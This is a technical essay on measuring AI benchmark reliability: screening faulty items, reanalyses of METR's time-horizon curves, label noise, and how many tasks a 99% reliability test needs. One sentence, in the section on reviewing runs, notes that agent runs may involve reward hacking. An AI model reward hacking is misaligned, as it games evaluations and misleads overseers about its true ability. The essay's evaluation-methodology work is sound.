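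Hardy and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, high-school mathematics questions from MMLU (HS Math), and five other MMLU subjects. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad item ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Ranking items at random would give an AUC of 0.5. Mokken's Z, one of the rival statistics, uses the same covariances as H but measures how far they exceed the level expected by chance.

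| Statistic, full data | HS Math | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Average correlation | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Mokken's Z | 0.788 | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Two-parameter discrimination | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 |

The new coefficient is clearly better than Z and the two-parameter model on HS Math. On GSM8K the four methods are practically tied, and on the five MMLU subjects Z is slightly ahead.

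Hardy and colleagues compared the method with H itself only in a harder test, in which they repeatedly drew 50 systems and 200 items at random from each benchmark. They did this 20 times per benchmark and ranked more than 100 statistics:

| Statistic, 50 systems and 200 items | HS Math | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 12.7 |
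| Two-parameter discrimination | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 19.3 |
| Mokken's Z | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 34.0 |
| H for each item | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 35.3 |

The benchmark figures look like AUCs, since the least useful statistics score 0.50, although the caption labels them percentile ranks. The signed isotonic R² had the best average rank, but its lead over the two-parameter model is small. Compared with H, it scores 0.06 higher on HS Math and 0.04 higher on GSM8K, but no higher on the five MMLU subjects.

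The reference labels may also favour methods based on correlations. Hardy and colleagues took them from *Fantastic Bugs* and an earlier re-annotation project. For the five MMLU subjects, *Fantastic Bugs* had sent experts only the 50 items that looked worst on another measure of correlation between items. If nobody checked the rest, any bad items among them count as good, and a method that finds different kinds of fault gets no credit for them. The GSM8K labels depend less on this selection, and the methods hardly differ on that benchmark.

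### Faults that screening can't explain or detect

A low score doesn't show what is wrong with an item. In the expert reviews for *Fantastic Bugs*, up to 84% of the 50 most suspicious items in a benchmark had real flaws, but the flaws varied widely. One GSM8K question has the answer $7, and the grader rejected $7.00 even though prices in the question have two decimal places. A safety question asks for a story about a "bird", meaning a woman, who schemes her way up the corporate ladder. Systems that misread the slang and wrote about actual birds got better scores. Neither item has a wrong answer key, and finding these problems requires reading both the questions and the responses.

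The method also assumes that one ability dominates the results. If a benchmark deliberately includes a few tasks that need a different skill, those tasks may have low or negative correlations with the rest even though nothing is wrong with them. Hardy and colleagues recommend screening such benchmarks one topic at a time. They suspect that one ability does dominate in language models, because the models all learn to predict internet text. The good results on five very different MMLU subjects are consistent with this, though the same doubt about the labels applies.

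Faults that several items share are harder to detect. If a family of 16 tasks uses one grader that rejects a common answer format, systems that use that format will fail all 16 and other systems may pass them. The tasks then correlate strongly with each other, so the fault raises their scalability coefficients instead of lowering them. This violates local independence, because results depend on answer format as well as ability. *Violations of local stochastic independence exaggerate scalability in Mokken scaling analysis* is about the same problem in a Chinese version of a health questionnaire. In a suite with many task families, like METR's, an evaluator can reduce the problem by comparing each task only with tasks from other families.

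## One curve shape shared by many AI systems

Barry used monotone splines and isotonic fits in place of the logistic formula, but estimated each AI system's curve from that system's results alone. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one monotone shape to 26 systems at once. If a bend in the curve comes from the tasks, it should appear in the results of every system that attempts them.

They define a time horizon without assuming a formula for the success curve. They take p(t) to be a system's average success rate on tasks picked at random from all those of length t, and assume only that it falls as t grows. Different curves are then estimates of the same quantity, and evaluators can compare them on tasks left out of the fit.

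### Model 1: one spline for every system

Nguyen and Fithian's baseline is the logistic curve with a shared slope, which had predicted best in METR's March note:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = αⱼ − β log₂ t

Each system j has its own ability αⱼ, and β is the same for all of them. Model 1 changes one thing:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = αⱼ − β f(log₂ t)

The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI systems. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces that join at points called knots. Nguyen and Fithian used four knots between the two ends and required f to rise as human time increases.

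Doubling f and halving β would leave every prediction unchanged, so f is set equal to log₂ t at the shortest and longest tasks. β is then the average drop in the log-odds of success for each doubling of task length across the suite. Where f rises faster than log₂ t, difficulty rises faster than average, and where f is flat, longer tasks are no harder.

As with the shared-slope logistic, two systems' log-odds differ by the same amount, αⱼ − αₖ, at every task length. Their curves therefore can't cross, which is a form of double monotonicity.

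### Model 2: tasks of the same length can differ

Model 1 treats all one-hour tasks as equally difficult. Model 2 is an item response model that gives each task its own difficulty and describes the results in four steps:

1. A task's difficulty θᵢ is f(log₂ t) plus two random amounts, one shared by its whole task family and one for the task alone. Both come from normal distributions whose spread can change with task length.
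2. A system of ability αⱼ has a typical chance σ(αⱼ − βθᵢ) of solving a task of that difficulty.
3. Its actual chance on that task comes from a beta distribution around the typical one, because a system may be unusually good or bad at a particular task.
4. Each run then passes or fails independently with that actual chance.

The third step accounts for the correlation between repeated runs, which made 83% of run sets unanimous, compared with the baseline's prediction of about 60%.

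Some of that excess comes from differences between tasks. If most systems fail a task that should be easy given its length, Model 2 raises the task's estimated difficulty. If only one system fails it, but does so on every run, the model accounts for the failure through the beta distribution. A correlation parameter ρ, the same for all systems, controls the spread of that distribution.

For example, suppose a system makes six runs at each task and succeeds on half of its runs on average. If the runs were independent, all six would have the same result on only 3% of tasks. That share rises to 9% with ρ = 0.1, the value Barry assumed, and to 63% with ρ = 2/3, which is close to GPT-5's actual share near its 50% horizon. However, some of the agreement among GPT-5's runs reflects differences in difficulty that Model 2 would assign to θᵢ.

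Nguyen and Fithian fit Model 2 by expectation–maximization, which repeats two steps. It estimates each task's difficulty from the current abilities and f, then uses those difficulties to improve the abilities and f. The success curve is the average of σ(αⱼ − βθ) over the difficulties that a new task of length t, from a new family, might have.

### Twelve scores on unseen task families

To compare the curves, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted each curve to four groups and used it to predict results on the fifth, then repeated this until they had predicted every group. They scored the predictions in four ways.

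The log score and the Brier score, which is the squared error of a predicted probability, evaluate the whole curve. Two "elementary" scores evaluate only the horizons at 50% and 80%. For an 80% horizon, a failure on a task shorter than the horizon adds a penalty of 0.8 points, and a success on a longer task adds 0.2. If a system's success rate on tasks just past its estimated horizon is r, extending the horizon to include them changes the average penalty on those tasks from 0.2r to 0.8(1 − r). This lowers the penalty only if r is above 80%, so the correct horizon has the lowest penalty on average. The score at a single success rate is noisy, so it was averaged over a range of five percentage points on either side.

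They calculated each score with three sets of weights: equal weight for every task, equal weight for every family, and METR's compromise between the two. This made 12 scores. Models 1 and 2 beat the baseline on all 12, and the baseline beat METR's original curves on 11.

The 12 scores all use the same predictions, so they are much weaker evidence than 12 separate tests. Most of the gain comes from six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most systems, the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest systems, the two new models and the baseline give nearly the same curve.

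### Why a shared spline succeeded

Barry had also tried monotone splines, but they did not beat the shared-slope logistic. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because he fitted a separate spline to each system.

A system's results show the shape of its curve mainly at task lengths where success is uncertain. If each system had its own spline, the shape at other lengths would be estimated from almost no information, and the spline could also bend to follow a few lucky or unlucky results. With 15 knots for each of 26 systems, the splines could bend in 390 places.

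When all systems share one spline, the weaker ones determine its shape for short tasks and the stronger ones for long tasks. Each system then needs only one number of its own. Because the shape is fitted to all the systems together, one system's odd results have little influence on it.

Sharing one curve shape across systems doesn't reduce the influence of odd tasks, because all the systems attempt the same ones. The tests on unseen task families give some protection, since a bend caused by a single family would not improve predictions for the others. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated the task difficulties first, without human times, and then fitted f to them. This did nearly as well as Models 1 and 2.

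### Difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes

The fitted f is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. For AI systems, METR's 30-minute tasks are on average only slightly harder than its 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

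Suppose the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 for each doubling of task length, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where they fall by only 0.3 in total. A system that solves 50% of two-minute tasks then solves 43% of half-hour tasks. If it improves enough to solve 57% of two-minute tasks, its 50% horizon rises from 2 to 30 minutes. The next 15-fold increase, to seven and a half hours, requires nearly eight times as large an improvement in log-odds.

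A straight line can't follow this bend, so it misplaces the 50% point for systems in that range. For some of these systems, Nguyen and Fithian's new horizon estimates fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

METR's logistic curve uses results from the whole suite, so it measures overall ability well even where it puts the 50% point at the wrong length. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities αⱼ from Model 2 to match METR's horizons as closely as possible, the R² was 0.996. The abilities matched METR's horizons better than Model 2's own horizons did.

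The flat stretch may be peculiar to this collection of tasks. METR (2026) warned in its March note that the types of task that happen to be common at a given length have a large influence on the results. The flat stretch may also explain the 70% ceiling that a commenter on *How to game the METR plot* found after leaving out the shortest tasks. Without those tasks, the top of the average curve is mostly the flat stretch, and anyone fitting a four-parameter curve can easily mistake that plateau for an upper asymptote.

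### A typical task or a random one

Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length also affect what an 80% horizon means. Jonas Moss (2026) raised this problem in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, which reanalyses METR's results with a Bayesian item response model. The model gives each task its own discrimination and difficulty. Average difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, and individual tasks scatter around that line.

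Moss distinguishes two kinds of 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is the length at which a system has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it solves 80% of tasks picked at random. The two agree at 50% because easy and hard tasks balance out. At 80%, an unusually easy task can raise the chance of success by at most 20 percentage points, while an unusually hard one can lower it by up to 80.

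To see the size of the effect, take a system with a 50% horizon of two hours whose log-odds fall by 1 for each doubling of length. Suppose that at every length, a third of tasks are as hard as typical tasks 16 times as long, and another third are as easy as typical tasks 16 times shorter:

| Task length | Easy third | Typical third | Hard third | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 99.96% | 98% | 43% | 80% |
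| 46 minutes | 99.5% | 80% | 7% | 62% |
| 2 hours | 98% | 50% | 2% | 50% |

The typical 80% horizon is 46 minutes, and the marginal one is nine minutes. In Moss's fit, the scatter in task difficulty was at least as wide, and a sizable share of tasks were as hard as typical tasks 22 times as long.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, while METR reported about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR was reporting something close to the typical horizon and that its 80% figures were too high by roughly a factor of ten.

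The choice of definition also affects forecasts. If ability keeps growing at a steady rate, Moss's model predicts that AI systems will reach an 80% horizon of one month in February 2029 by the typical definition and in October 2030 by the marginal one. Moss tried four growth trends, which fitted past data equally well but gave very different forecasts. One of them levels off, which limits how far ability grows over the years and is unrelated to a ceiling on the success curve.

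### Replies from Kwa and Barry

Kwa and Barry replied to Moss online. They agreed that the marginal horizon is the right one to report but disputed that METR had been reporting the typical one. Kwa wrote that METR never calculates an average difficulty for tasks of a given length. It fits its curve to every run at every task, so the result should be closer to the marginal horizon.

Barry added that the slope of METR's curve should already reflect the differences between tasks. A standard approximation supports this. If difficulty is normally distributed with a standard deviation of s logits, average success closely follows a logistic curve whose slope is the original slope divided by √(1 + πs²/8). With s = 3, the new slope is a little less than half the original. A logistic regression that ignores differences in difficulty will find roughly this shallower slope.

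The match is worse when the differences are not normally distributed. In the three-group example, a logistic curve fitted to tasks spread evenly from one second to about 30 hours gives an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which is closer to the marginal value of nine minutes than to the typical value of 46. Moss withdrew the statement that METR's method gives the typical horizon, and thought it measured "something else entirely".

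Kwa also expected the marginal horizon to be longer than METR's figure, because errors in the recorded human times flatten METR's curve too. Removing them should make the curve steeper and raise the 80% horizon. But for the model Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss found a marginal horizon of only five minutes, compared with METR's 42, and a typical horizon of about 110 minutes.

Barry had built his own Bayesian model, which also calculated marginal horizons. For the best recent systems, his 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. He noted that his 50% horizons were often somewhat longer too, probably because of how he selected the data, and that most of the differences were within the margin of uncertainty.

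Barry thinks the gap between his results and Moss's probably comes from the tasks whose human times are only estimates. Moss used one measure of scatter for all tasks, so a badly estimated time counts as a difference in difficulty. Barry handled tasks with estimated times and tasks with measured times separately, and based his horizons on the measured ones. Nguyen and Fithian's Model 2, like Moss's model, doesn't separate the two groups, although its scatter can vary with task length.

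The appropriate scatter depends on how the horizon will be used. A manager who guesses that a job would take an employee an hour may be wrong about the time, and the job may also be unusually hard for an AI system. Someone who has timed the job faces only the second uncertainty. Barry's horizons therefore suit tasks of known length better, while Moss's approach is closer to the manager's situation if the manager's guesses are about as accurate as METR's.

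Moss admitted that treating the human times as exact made the model's intervals too narrow, and thought that any estimate of the 80% horizon would depend heavily on the prior. METR's estimate of 15 minutes and Moss's of 21.1 also both fall in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which adds to the uncertainty. If difficulty there rises as little as in the earlier illustration, a system that solves 82% of two-minute tasks still solves 77% of half-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon could be almost anywhere in that range.

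### A broken task is like an infinitely hard one

Variation in difficulty can also look like a ceiling. Suppose 2% of the tasks at every length have graders that reject all correct work. In an item response model, such a task behaves exactly like one of infinite difficulty, since no system ever passes it. Average success at length t is then

0.98 × σ(αⱼ − β f(log₂ t))

which is a success curve with a ceiling of 98%. A ceiling can therefore come from a spread of difficulties in which a few tasks are impossible, even if no system ever slips.

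Moss's model and Model 2 both assume that every task has finite difficulty. If all 26 systems fail a three-second task on every run, their results alone would push its estimated difficulty up without limit, and only the assumed distribution of difficulty keeps the estimate finite. A few such tasks widen the estimated scatter in difficulty at short lengths, which lowers every system's predicted success rate there. On a plot of existing systems, this lower rate may be indistinguishable from a ceiling.

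The two explanations make different predictions about stronger systems. In both rows of this table, a system's ability starts out 10 logits above the difficulty of a typical short task and then rises by 4 logits:

| Source of failures on short tasks | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty varies, with a standard deviation of 4.5 logits | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 2% of tasks are broken | 2.0% | 2.0% |

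An evaluator can keep testing new systems on the same short tasks to help tell whether the failed ones are hard or broken. Stronger systems will start to pass tasks that are merely hard, but every future system will fail the broken ones.

Slips are a third source of failures on short tasks, and Model 2 has no separate parameter for them. Its beta distribution can make a system's results on a task more or less consistent, but it doesn't change the average success rate, so it can't represent a constant 1% rate of careless failures.

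### What remains untested near 100%

Neither reanalysis includes an upper asymptote, so both assume that success on every task approaches 100% as ability rises. Nguyen and Fithian's scores provide little evidence about this assumption. The highest horizon they score is at 80%, and even with the averaging, that score covers only success rates up to 85%. The log and Brier scores include very easy tasks but combine them with all the others.

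Model 1 would fit especially poorly if all systems shared a ceiling on their success rate. Suppose a weak system solves 90% of one-minute tasks and a strong one has an ability 4 logits higher. Model 1 then predicts that the strong system solves 99.8% of them. But if 2% of those tasks are broken, no system can solve more than 98%. Flattening the spline at the short end can't correct this, because it would change the weak system's log-odds by the same amount.

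Because the systems share one curve shape, the strong system's predicted reliability on short tasks depends partly on the results of much weaker systems on those tasks. This makes the estimates more stable, and it is useful if difficulty and ability combine as the formula requires. But a precise estimate of the shared shape doesn't show that the formula still holds at 99% reliability.

The plots of fitted curves against observed success rates don't settle the matter either. Nguyen and Fithian group tasks whose lengths are within a factor of four and calculate 95% intervals with a formula that treats runs as independent. When every run in a group succeeds, the formula gives an interval of zero width at 100%, although a system with a true success rate of 95% would pass 30 runs out of 30 about one time in five.

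Adding an upper asymptote to Model 1 and scoring it on unseen families would be a more direct test, especially if the scores covered only short tasks. Pooling 26 systems would help estimate how often systems slip in general. It would help much less with label noise, because one faulty grader can fail all 26 systems, and those failures would be evidence of only one fault.

### METR's November 2026 update

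Nguyen and Fithian thought it would be difficult to extend time horizons beyond the 30 hours that METR's tasks then covered. They also warned that difficulty might not keep rising in a straight line as tasks get longer. If all tasks taking between two days and two weeks were equally difficult, for example, a small gain in ability could make a system's horizon several times longer.

METR went beyond 30 hours on 20 November 2026. The update by Kinniment and colleagues has appendices on estimating difficulty and human times, time-horizon diagnostics, and the modelling method for a measure called MCI. The method METR described in May 2026 gave each system its own logistic curve, with its own slope and no ceiling.

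Barry noted in his reply to Moss that estimated times would matter more as tasks became longer and harder to time. Errors in those estimates would make difficulty look more scattered among the longest tasks, where METR most needs to locate the 50% horizons of the strongest systems.

METR also included tasks that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. When every system fails, as in the first task, the results can't show whether the task is too hard for all of them or the human graders are too strict. A program can't check this work automatically, so to find out, METR would need to know how often its graders accept evaluations designed by skilled people.

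## What measuring 99% reliability would require

In METR's January 2026 note, Kwa put the success rate an AI system needs to be worth using at 98% or more for jobs where reliability is critical and the results are hard to check. He estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with label noise far below 1%.

METR gives further reasons for not reporting the figure. The tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to get reliable human times. The result would also depend much more on the choice of method and on any broken tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of the design problem. Its 99% horizon is about 19 seconds on METR's standard curve but about two minutes on the fixed-slope curve, so an evaluator wouldn't know in advance which lengths need the most tasks.

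METR expects the true horizon at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons. This is reasonable if slopes stay roughly constant, because the 99% horizon is then a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. The expectation fails if systems' success rates have ceilings below 99%, because those systems would have no 99% horizon, however long their 50% horizon.

### Where the 300 tasks come from

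If a system succeeds on 99% of tasks of a given length, it passes n independent ones in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. For a perfect record to show with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 99%, this probability must be 5% or less:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The evaluator therefore needs 299 tasks, which matches Kwa's estimate. If the system fails one task, the same standard of evidence requires 473 tasks, and if it fails two, it requires 628. The evaluator has to choose beforehand how many tasks to use and how many failures to permit. Adding tasks after each failure until the system qualifies would give an unreliable system extra chances to pass.

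METR's current suite is too small for this test. Passing all 66 single-step tasks would show only that a system's success rate on such tasks is at least 95.6%. Even passing all 228 tasks, including those that take 30 hours, would support a lower bound of only 98.7%.

An evaluator who assumes a monotone curve needs fewer tasks of exactly one minute. If a system succeeds on less than 99% of one-minute tasks, it must also succeed on less than 99% of longer ones. A perfect record on 299 tasks of one minute or more is therefore enough to establish 99% reliability at one minute. But longer tasks make a perfect record less likely. With a slope of 0.6, making a task ten times longer multiplies the odds of failure by about four.

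Showing that a system exceeds 99% reliability at one task length is also easier than finding the length at which it drops below 99%. If a system fails three of 300 one-minute tasks, the obvious estimate of its 99% horizon is one minute, but the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. On a shallow curve, a modest difference in failure rate corresponds to a large difference in task length, so with a logistic slope of 0.6, the 99% horizon could be anywhere from 10 seconds to 14 minutes.

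### How much label noise the test can stand

If each task has a 1% chance of being broken, a system that never makes a mistake passes all 299 tasks about 5% of the time. If that chance is 0.1%, the system passes them all about 74% of the time.

A larger test that allows a few failures is more tolerant of low noise, as this table shows. The failures can come from the system, the tasks or both.

| Total failure rate | 299 tasks, no failures allowed | 473 tasks, one allowed | 628 tasks, two allowed |
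|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% pass | 92% pass | 97% pass |
| 0.2% | 55% pass | 76% pass | 87% pass |
| 0.5% | 22% pass | 32% pass | 39% pass |
| 1% | 5% pass | 5% pass | 5% pass |

Even with perfect grading, a system that is 99.5% reliable fails the shortest test for 99% reliability more than three times in four. If graders mark 1% of correct answers wrong, a larger test doesn't help, because a flawless system then has the same measured failure rate that the test is designed to reject.

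Every flawless system would fail the same broken tasks, and running the suite again would give the same result. The 5% is therefore the chance that the evaluator builds a suite with no broken tasks.

Kwa warns that a benchmark that saturates at 98% because of such faults would give every AI system a 99% horizon of zero. An evaluator would get this result by reading the horizon directly from the observed success rates or from an isotonic fit. METR's logistic curve would still give a positive figure, perhaps a few seconds, because it always reaches 99% at some length. That figure would look like a measurement even though no system had reached 99% at any task length.

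When a system is 99% reliable, graders distort its failure rate more by rejecting good work than by accepting bad work. If the system fails 1% of tasks and the graders accept a tenth of its bad work, the observed failure rate falls only to 0.9%. If they instead reject 1% of its good work, the rate almost doubles. An evaluator of highly reliable systems should therefore look first for tests that are too strict. The exception is a wrong answer key that matches a system's own mistake, which hides that failure completely.

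### Related tasks, repeated runs and rare kinds of failure

The 299 tasks must be independent, and tasks from one family are not. If each family has m tasks and the correlation between results within a family is ρ, then n tasks provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. METR's suite has about three tasks per family. With a correlation of 0.5, the evaluator would need about 600 tasks to match 299 independent ones. In families of 16, it would take more than 2,500. If the correlation were 1, only the number of families would count.

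The same formula applies to repeated runs of a task. METR launches six runs per task, and in most sets the runs either all succeed or all fail. With a correlation of two-thirds between runs, 50 tasks with six runs each give 300 results but only as much information as about 69 independent ones. A perfect record would support a success rate of about 96%. To match 299 independent tasks, the evaluator would need about 216 tasks and nearly 1,300 runs, so the extra runs reduce the number of tasks needed, but not by much.

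Fixing problems and reviewing runs is a bigger obstacle than executing the runs. METR says that the roughly 1,000 runs in one of its evaluations should take only about a day. In practice the process takes at least one to two weeks, because infrastructure breaks, tasks need fixing, and several people have to review runs that may involve reward hacking. To measure 99% reliability, the evaluator would have to be sure that every interrupted run was an infrastructure fault and not the system's own failure, because three misclassified runs in 300 would equal the entire 1% of failures allowed.

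Kwa's other condition is that the tasks be diverse. A benchmark can contain hundreds of sound tasks and still omit a kind that the system tends to fail. If that kind makes up 1% of real work, an evaluator must sample 299 tasks at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one example. This is the same calculation as before, with the chance of drawing the difficult kind in place of the chance of failure.

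*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) reports failures of this sort. Some systems answered incorrectly when asked which of two events happened second. Vendrow and colleagues generated more questions of this form, and three systems, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, failed over 85% of them, usually by naming the first event, while other systems had no trouble. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up when a division already gave a whole number, and it did so 20% of the time when the correct answer was a prime number.

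A slip rate describes either weakness poorly. The failures are scattered across an ordinary benchmark, where each pattern may appear once or twice, but anyone who knows the pattern can predict them. A user whose work includes many such questions will see a failure rate far above the benchmark's average.

### Telling a 98% ceiling from a 99.5% ceiling

A system with a 98% ceiling has no 99% horizon, but one with Barry's 99.5% ceiling does. To tell the two ceilings apart, an evaluator needs tasks so easy that lack of ability causes almost no failures. On 523 independent tasks of this kind, a system with the 98% ceiling fails about 10.5 on average, and one with the 99.5% ceiling fails about 2.6. If the evaluator infers the higher ceiling from five or fewer failures and the lower one from six or more, the chance of a mistake is just under 5%, whichever of the two ceilings the system has.

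On 66 tasks, a system with a 98% ceiling would fail 1.3 on average and pass them all 26% of the time. A 99.5% ceiling would lower the average to 0.3 failures and raise the chance of a perfect record to 72%. Even a perfect record would therefore favour the higher ceiling by a factor of only 2.7.

These numbers hold only if the graders are correct. If 1.5% of the tasks are broken, a system with a true ceiling of 99.5% has an apparent ceiling of 98%, no matter how many tasks it attempts.

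### Too few AI systems to calibrate each task

An evaluator might try to estimate the faults in each task from the results of many AI systems. Showing with 95% confidence that one task's ceiling is at least 99% would require 299 independent systems that are certainly able to do the task, and all of them would have to pass. School testers fit the 4PL with thousands of respondents, but AI evaluators don't have nearly that many systems.

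SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) collected all 168 public runs on it. Each run combines a language model with a scaffold, the program that supplies its tools and prompts. Two runs had broken result files, one of which marked every task as unsolved despite a reported score of 69.6%. Even if all 166 remaining runs had solved a given task, that would show only that the task's ceiling is at least 98.2%. The best run solved 79% of the tasks, and 27 tasks went unsolved in every run.

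The 166 runs are not independent either, because they use only 111 different language models, and Bulut had to count all the runs that combined several models as a single model in that total. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that running the same system again doesn't add a respondent.

Their alternative is to record the probability each system assigns to the correct option, which gives more information than recording only whether the system chose it. In their simulations, adding systems with recorded probabilities improved the estimates for each item more than adding systems with pass/fail results. This is attractive at high reliability, since two systems may both answer correctly while one assigns the answer a probability of 97% and the other 99.9%. But the method works only for multiple-choice questions,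 and some developers don't release the probabilities. For systems that reason before answering, the probability also can't be read off directly.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well IRT works with the numbers of systems and items that benchmarks actually have. They took item parameters and distributions of ability from six widely used benchmarks and simulated results under three common IRT models. They then tried to recover the parameters with four estimation tools:

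- marginal maximum likelihood, the classical method, which averages over an assumed distribution of ability
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many random samples of the parameters in proportion to their plausibility
- variational inference, which replaces the exact calculation with a simpler approximation
- a neural network of the type that Zhou and colleagues used to estimate ceilings from 12 AI systems

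Across 18,000 simulated conditions, classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle such benchmarks gave unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few systems or when their abilities were not normally distributed. Both situations are common, because developers release systems in clusters of similar ability. Bulut's summary of one result is that item parameters were recovered poorly with 30 systems. An item's ceiling is harder to estimate than its difficulty, so the item ceilings that Zhou and colleagues report deserve little trust.

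Jiang and colleagues recommend that analysts simulate data from their own fitted model and check whether they can recover the parameters they put in. Bulut did this for a much simpler model, with one difficulty per task and no ceilings. With only about 27 to 54 simulated runs, the estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones, so a few dozen systems can be enough to rank tasks by difficulty. The check does not test whether the model itself is right, because the simulated data come from that model.

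### Samples for Mokken analysis

Models that drop the logistic formula still need many respondents. Straat, van der Ark and Sijtsma (2014), in *Minimum sample size requirements for Mokken scale analysis*, simulated two procedures that sort items into Mokken scales. To keep misplaced items to 5%, the procedures needed at least 250 to 500 respondents when the items were good and 1,250 to 1,750 when they were poor. Published studies had used between 133 and 15,022 respondents.

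Watson, Egberink and colleagues (2018), in *What are the minimal sample size requirements for Mokken scaling?*, checked these figures against real answers from 7,510 people to a 14-item well-being questionnaire. The simulations had suggested that 50 people would be adequate and 250 good for a scale of this quality. Watson and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of each size and counted how often the 95% confidence interval for a scalability coefficient extended below 0.3, the usual minimum.

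| People in sample | Whole scale | One item with a coefficient of 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 173 of 1,000 samples | 718 of 1,000 samples |
| 250 | 0 | 298 |
| 500 | 0 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 6 |

One study concluded that the minimum sample ranges from over 250 to over 1,000 people, depending on the goal. Judging a single item takes far more people than judging a whole scale, and benchmark auditors usually want to judge individual items.

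Most IRT studies of benchmarks include fewer than 200 AI systems, which is below even the lower figure. But finding a few wrong answer keys is less demanding than sorting items into scales, and automatic detection of wrong keys remained accurate with 57 systems. An auditor can therefore use a small set of systems to decide which items to read first, but not which to remove.

### What hand-cleaning removed

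Vendrow and colleagues cleaned 15 older benchmarks by hand to see whether systems that scored around 95% were really making mistakes on the remaining 5%. They gave the questions to several leading AI systems and read every question that at least one system got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One GSM8K problem, for example, mentions ten cattle stalls and later twenty. For a benchmark of questions about images, they relabelled every question they kept.

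In the other 14 benchmarks, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions and corrected the keys of another 26, so about 11% were faulty. They then counted how many failures remained for each system:

| Benchmark | Questions checked | Removed or corrected | Average failures before | Average failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) | 300 | 30 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 300 | 27 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
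| Winograd WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Bad questions caused about three-quarters of the apparent failures on SVAMP, half on GSM8K and a tenth on Winograd WSC. Applying the same correction for label noise to all three would have been badly wrong for at least two of them. In one of the real failures on Winograd WSC, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. Most of the systems answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

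Kwa considers METR's single-step tasks lower in quality than GSM8K. The tasks were still good enough for METR's purpose, estimating a long-run trend. If quality here includes correct grading, those tasks would need thorough checking before anyone used them to measure a 99% horizon.

The systems date from January 2025 or earlier, so their failure counts are weak evidence about current systems, but they do show how much a cleaned benchmark can establish. The best system, OpenAI's o1 with high reasoning effort, answered all 273 cleaned SVAMP questions correctly. That supports a success rate of at least 98.9%, and no other cleaned benchmark is large enough to raise that figure by even 0.1 percentage points. The smallest has 100 questions, and a system with a 1% failure rate would answer them all correctly 37% of the time. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks of this size can't reliably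 distinguish a failure rate of zero from one of 1%.

Evaluators can demonstrate 99% reliability on short, closed questions by pooling benchmarks, at least as an average over the pooled mixture. Across the six cleaned mathematics benchmarks, o1 failed three of 1,236 questions. If the questions are independent, its success rate was at least 99.3% with 95% confidence. Pooling the 14 text benchmarks would be less informative, because ten of o1's 13 failures came from two of them.

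### What cleaning leaves behind

If 11% of questions are faulty, a check that catches nine in ten of them leaves about 1% faulty. Reaching 0.1% requires catching 99 in 100. People who check questions also make mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues compared their labels on 100 high-school mathematics questions with an earlier re-annotation by 14 experts. The two agreed on 99 questions, and on the other, one of the experts had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. One error is too few to estimate a rate, but a 1% error rate would be enough to invalidate the 299-task test.

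Auditing only a sample of tasks can't establish that the noise is low enough. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of tasks are faulty, an evaluator would have to check 2,995 tasks and find no faults. If a benchmark has only a few hundred tasks, the evaluator has to check every one, preferably with two people checking independently.

Checking only the questions that some system failed saves a great deal of work, but it misses questions where the answer key is wrong and every system gives the same wrong answer. These shared mistakes are counted as successes. Checking a random sample of the questions that every system passed would give some idea of how often this happens.

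Programs that generate questions can avoid much of the problem. Two of the three logic benchmarks, whose questions came from such programs, had no faults. But generated questions tend to resemble one another, so an evaluator who uses them gets clean labels but loses the diversity that Kwa also requires.

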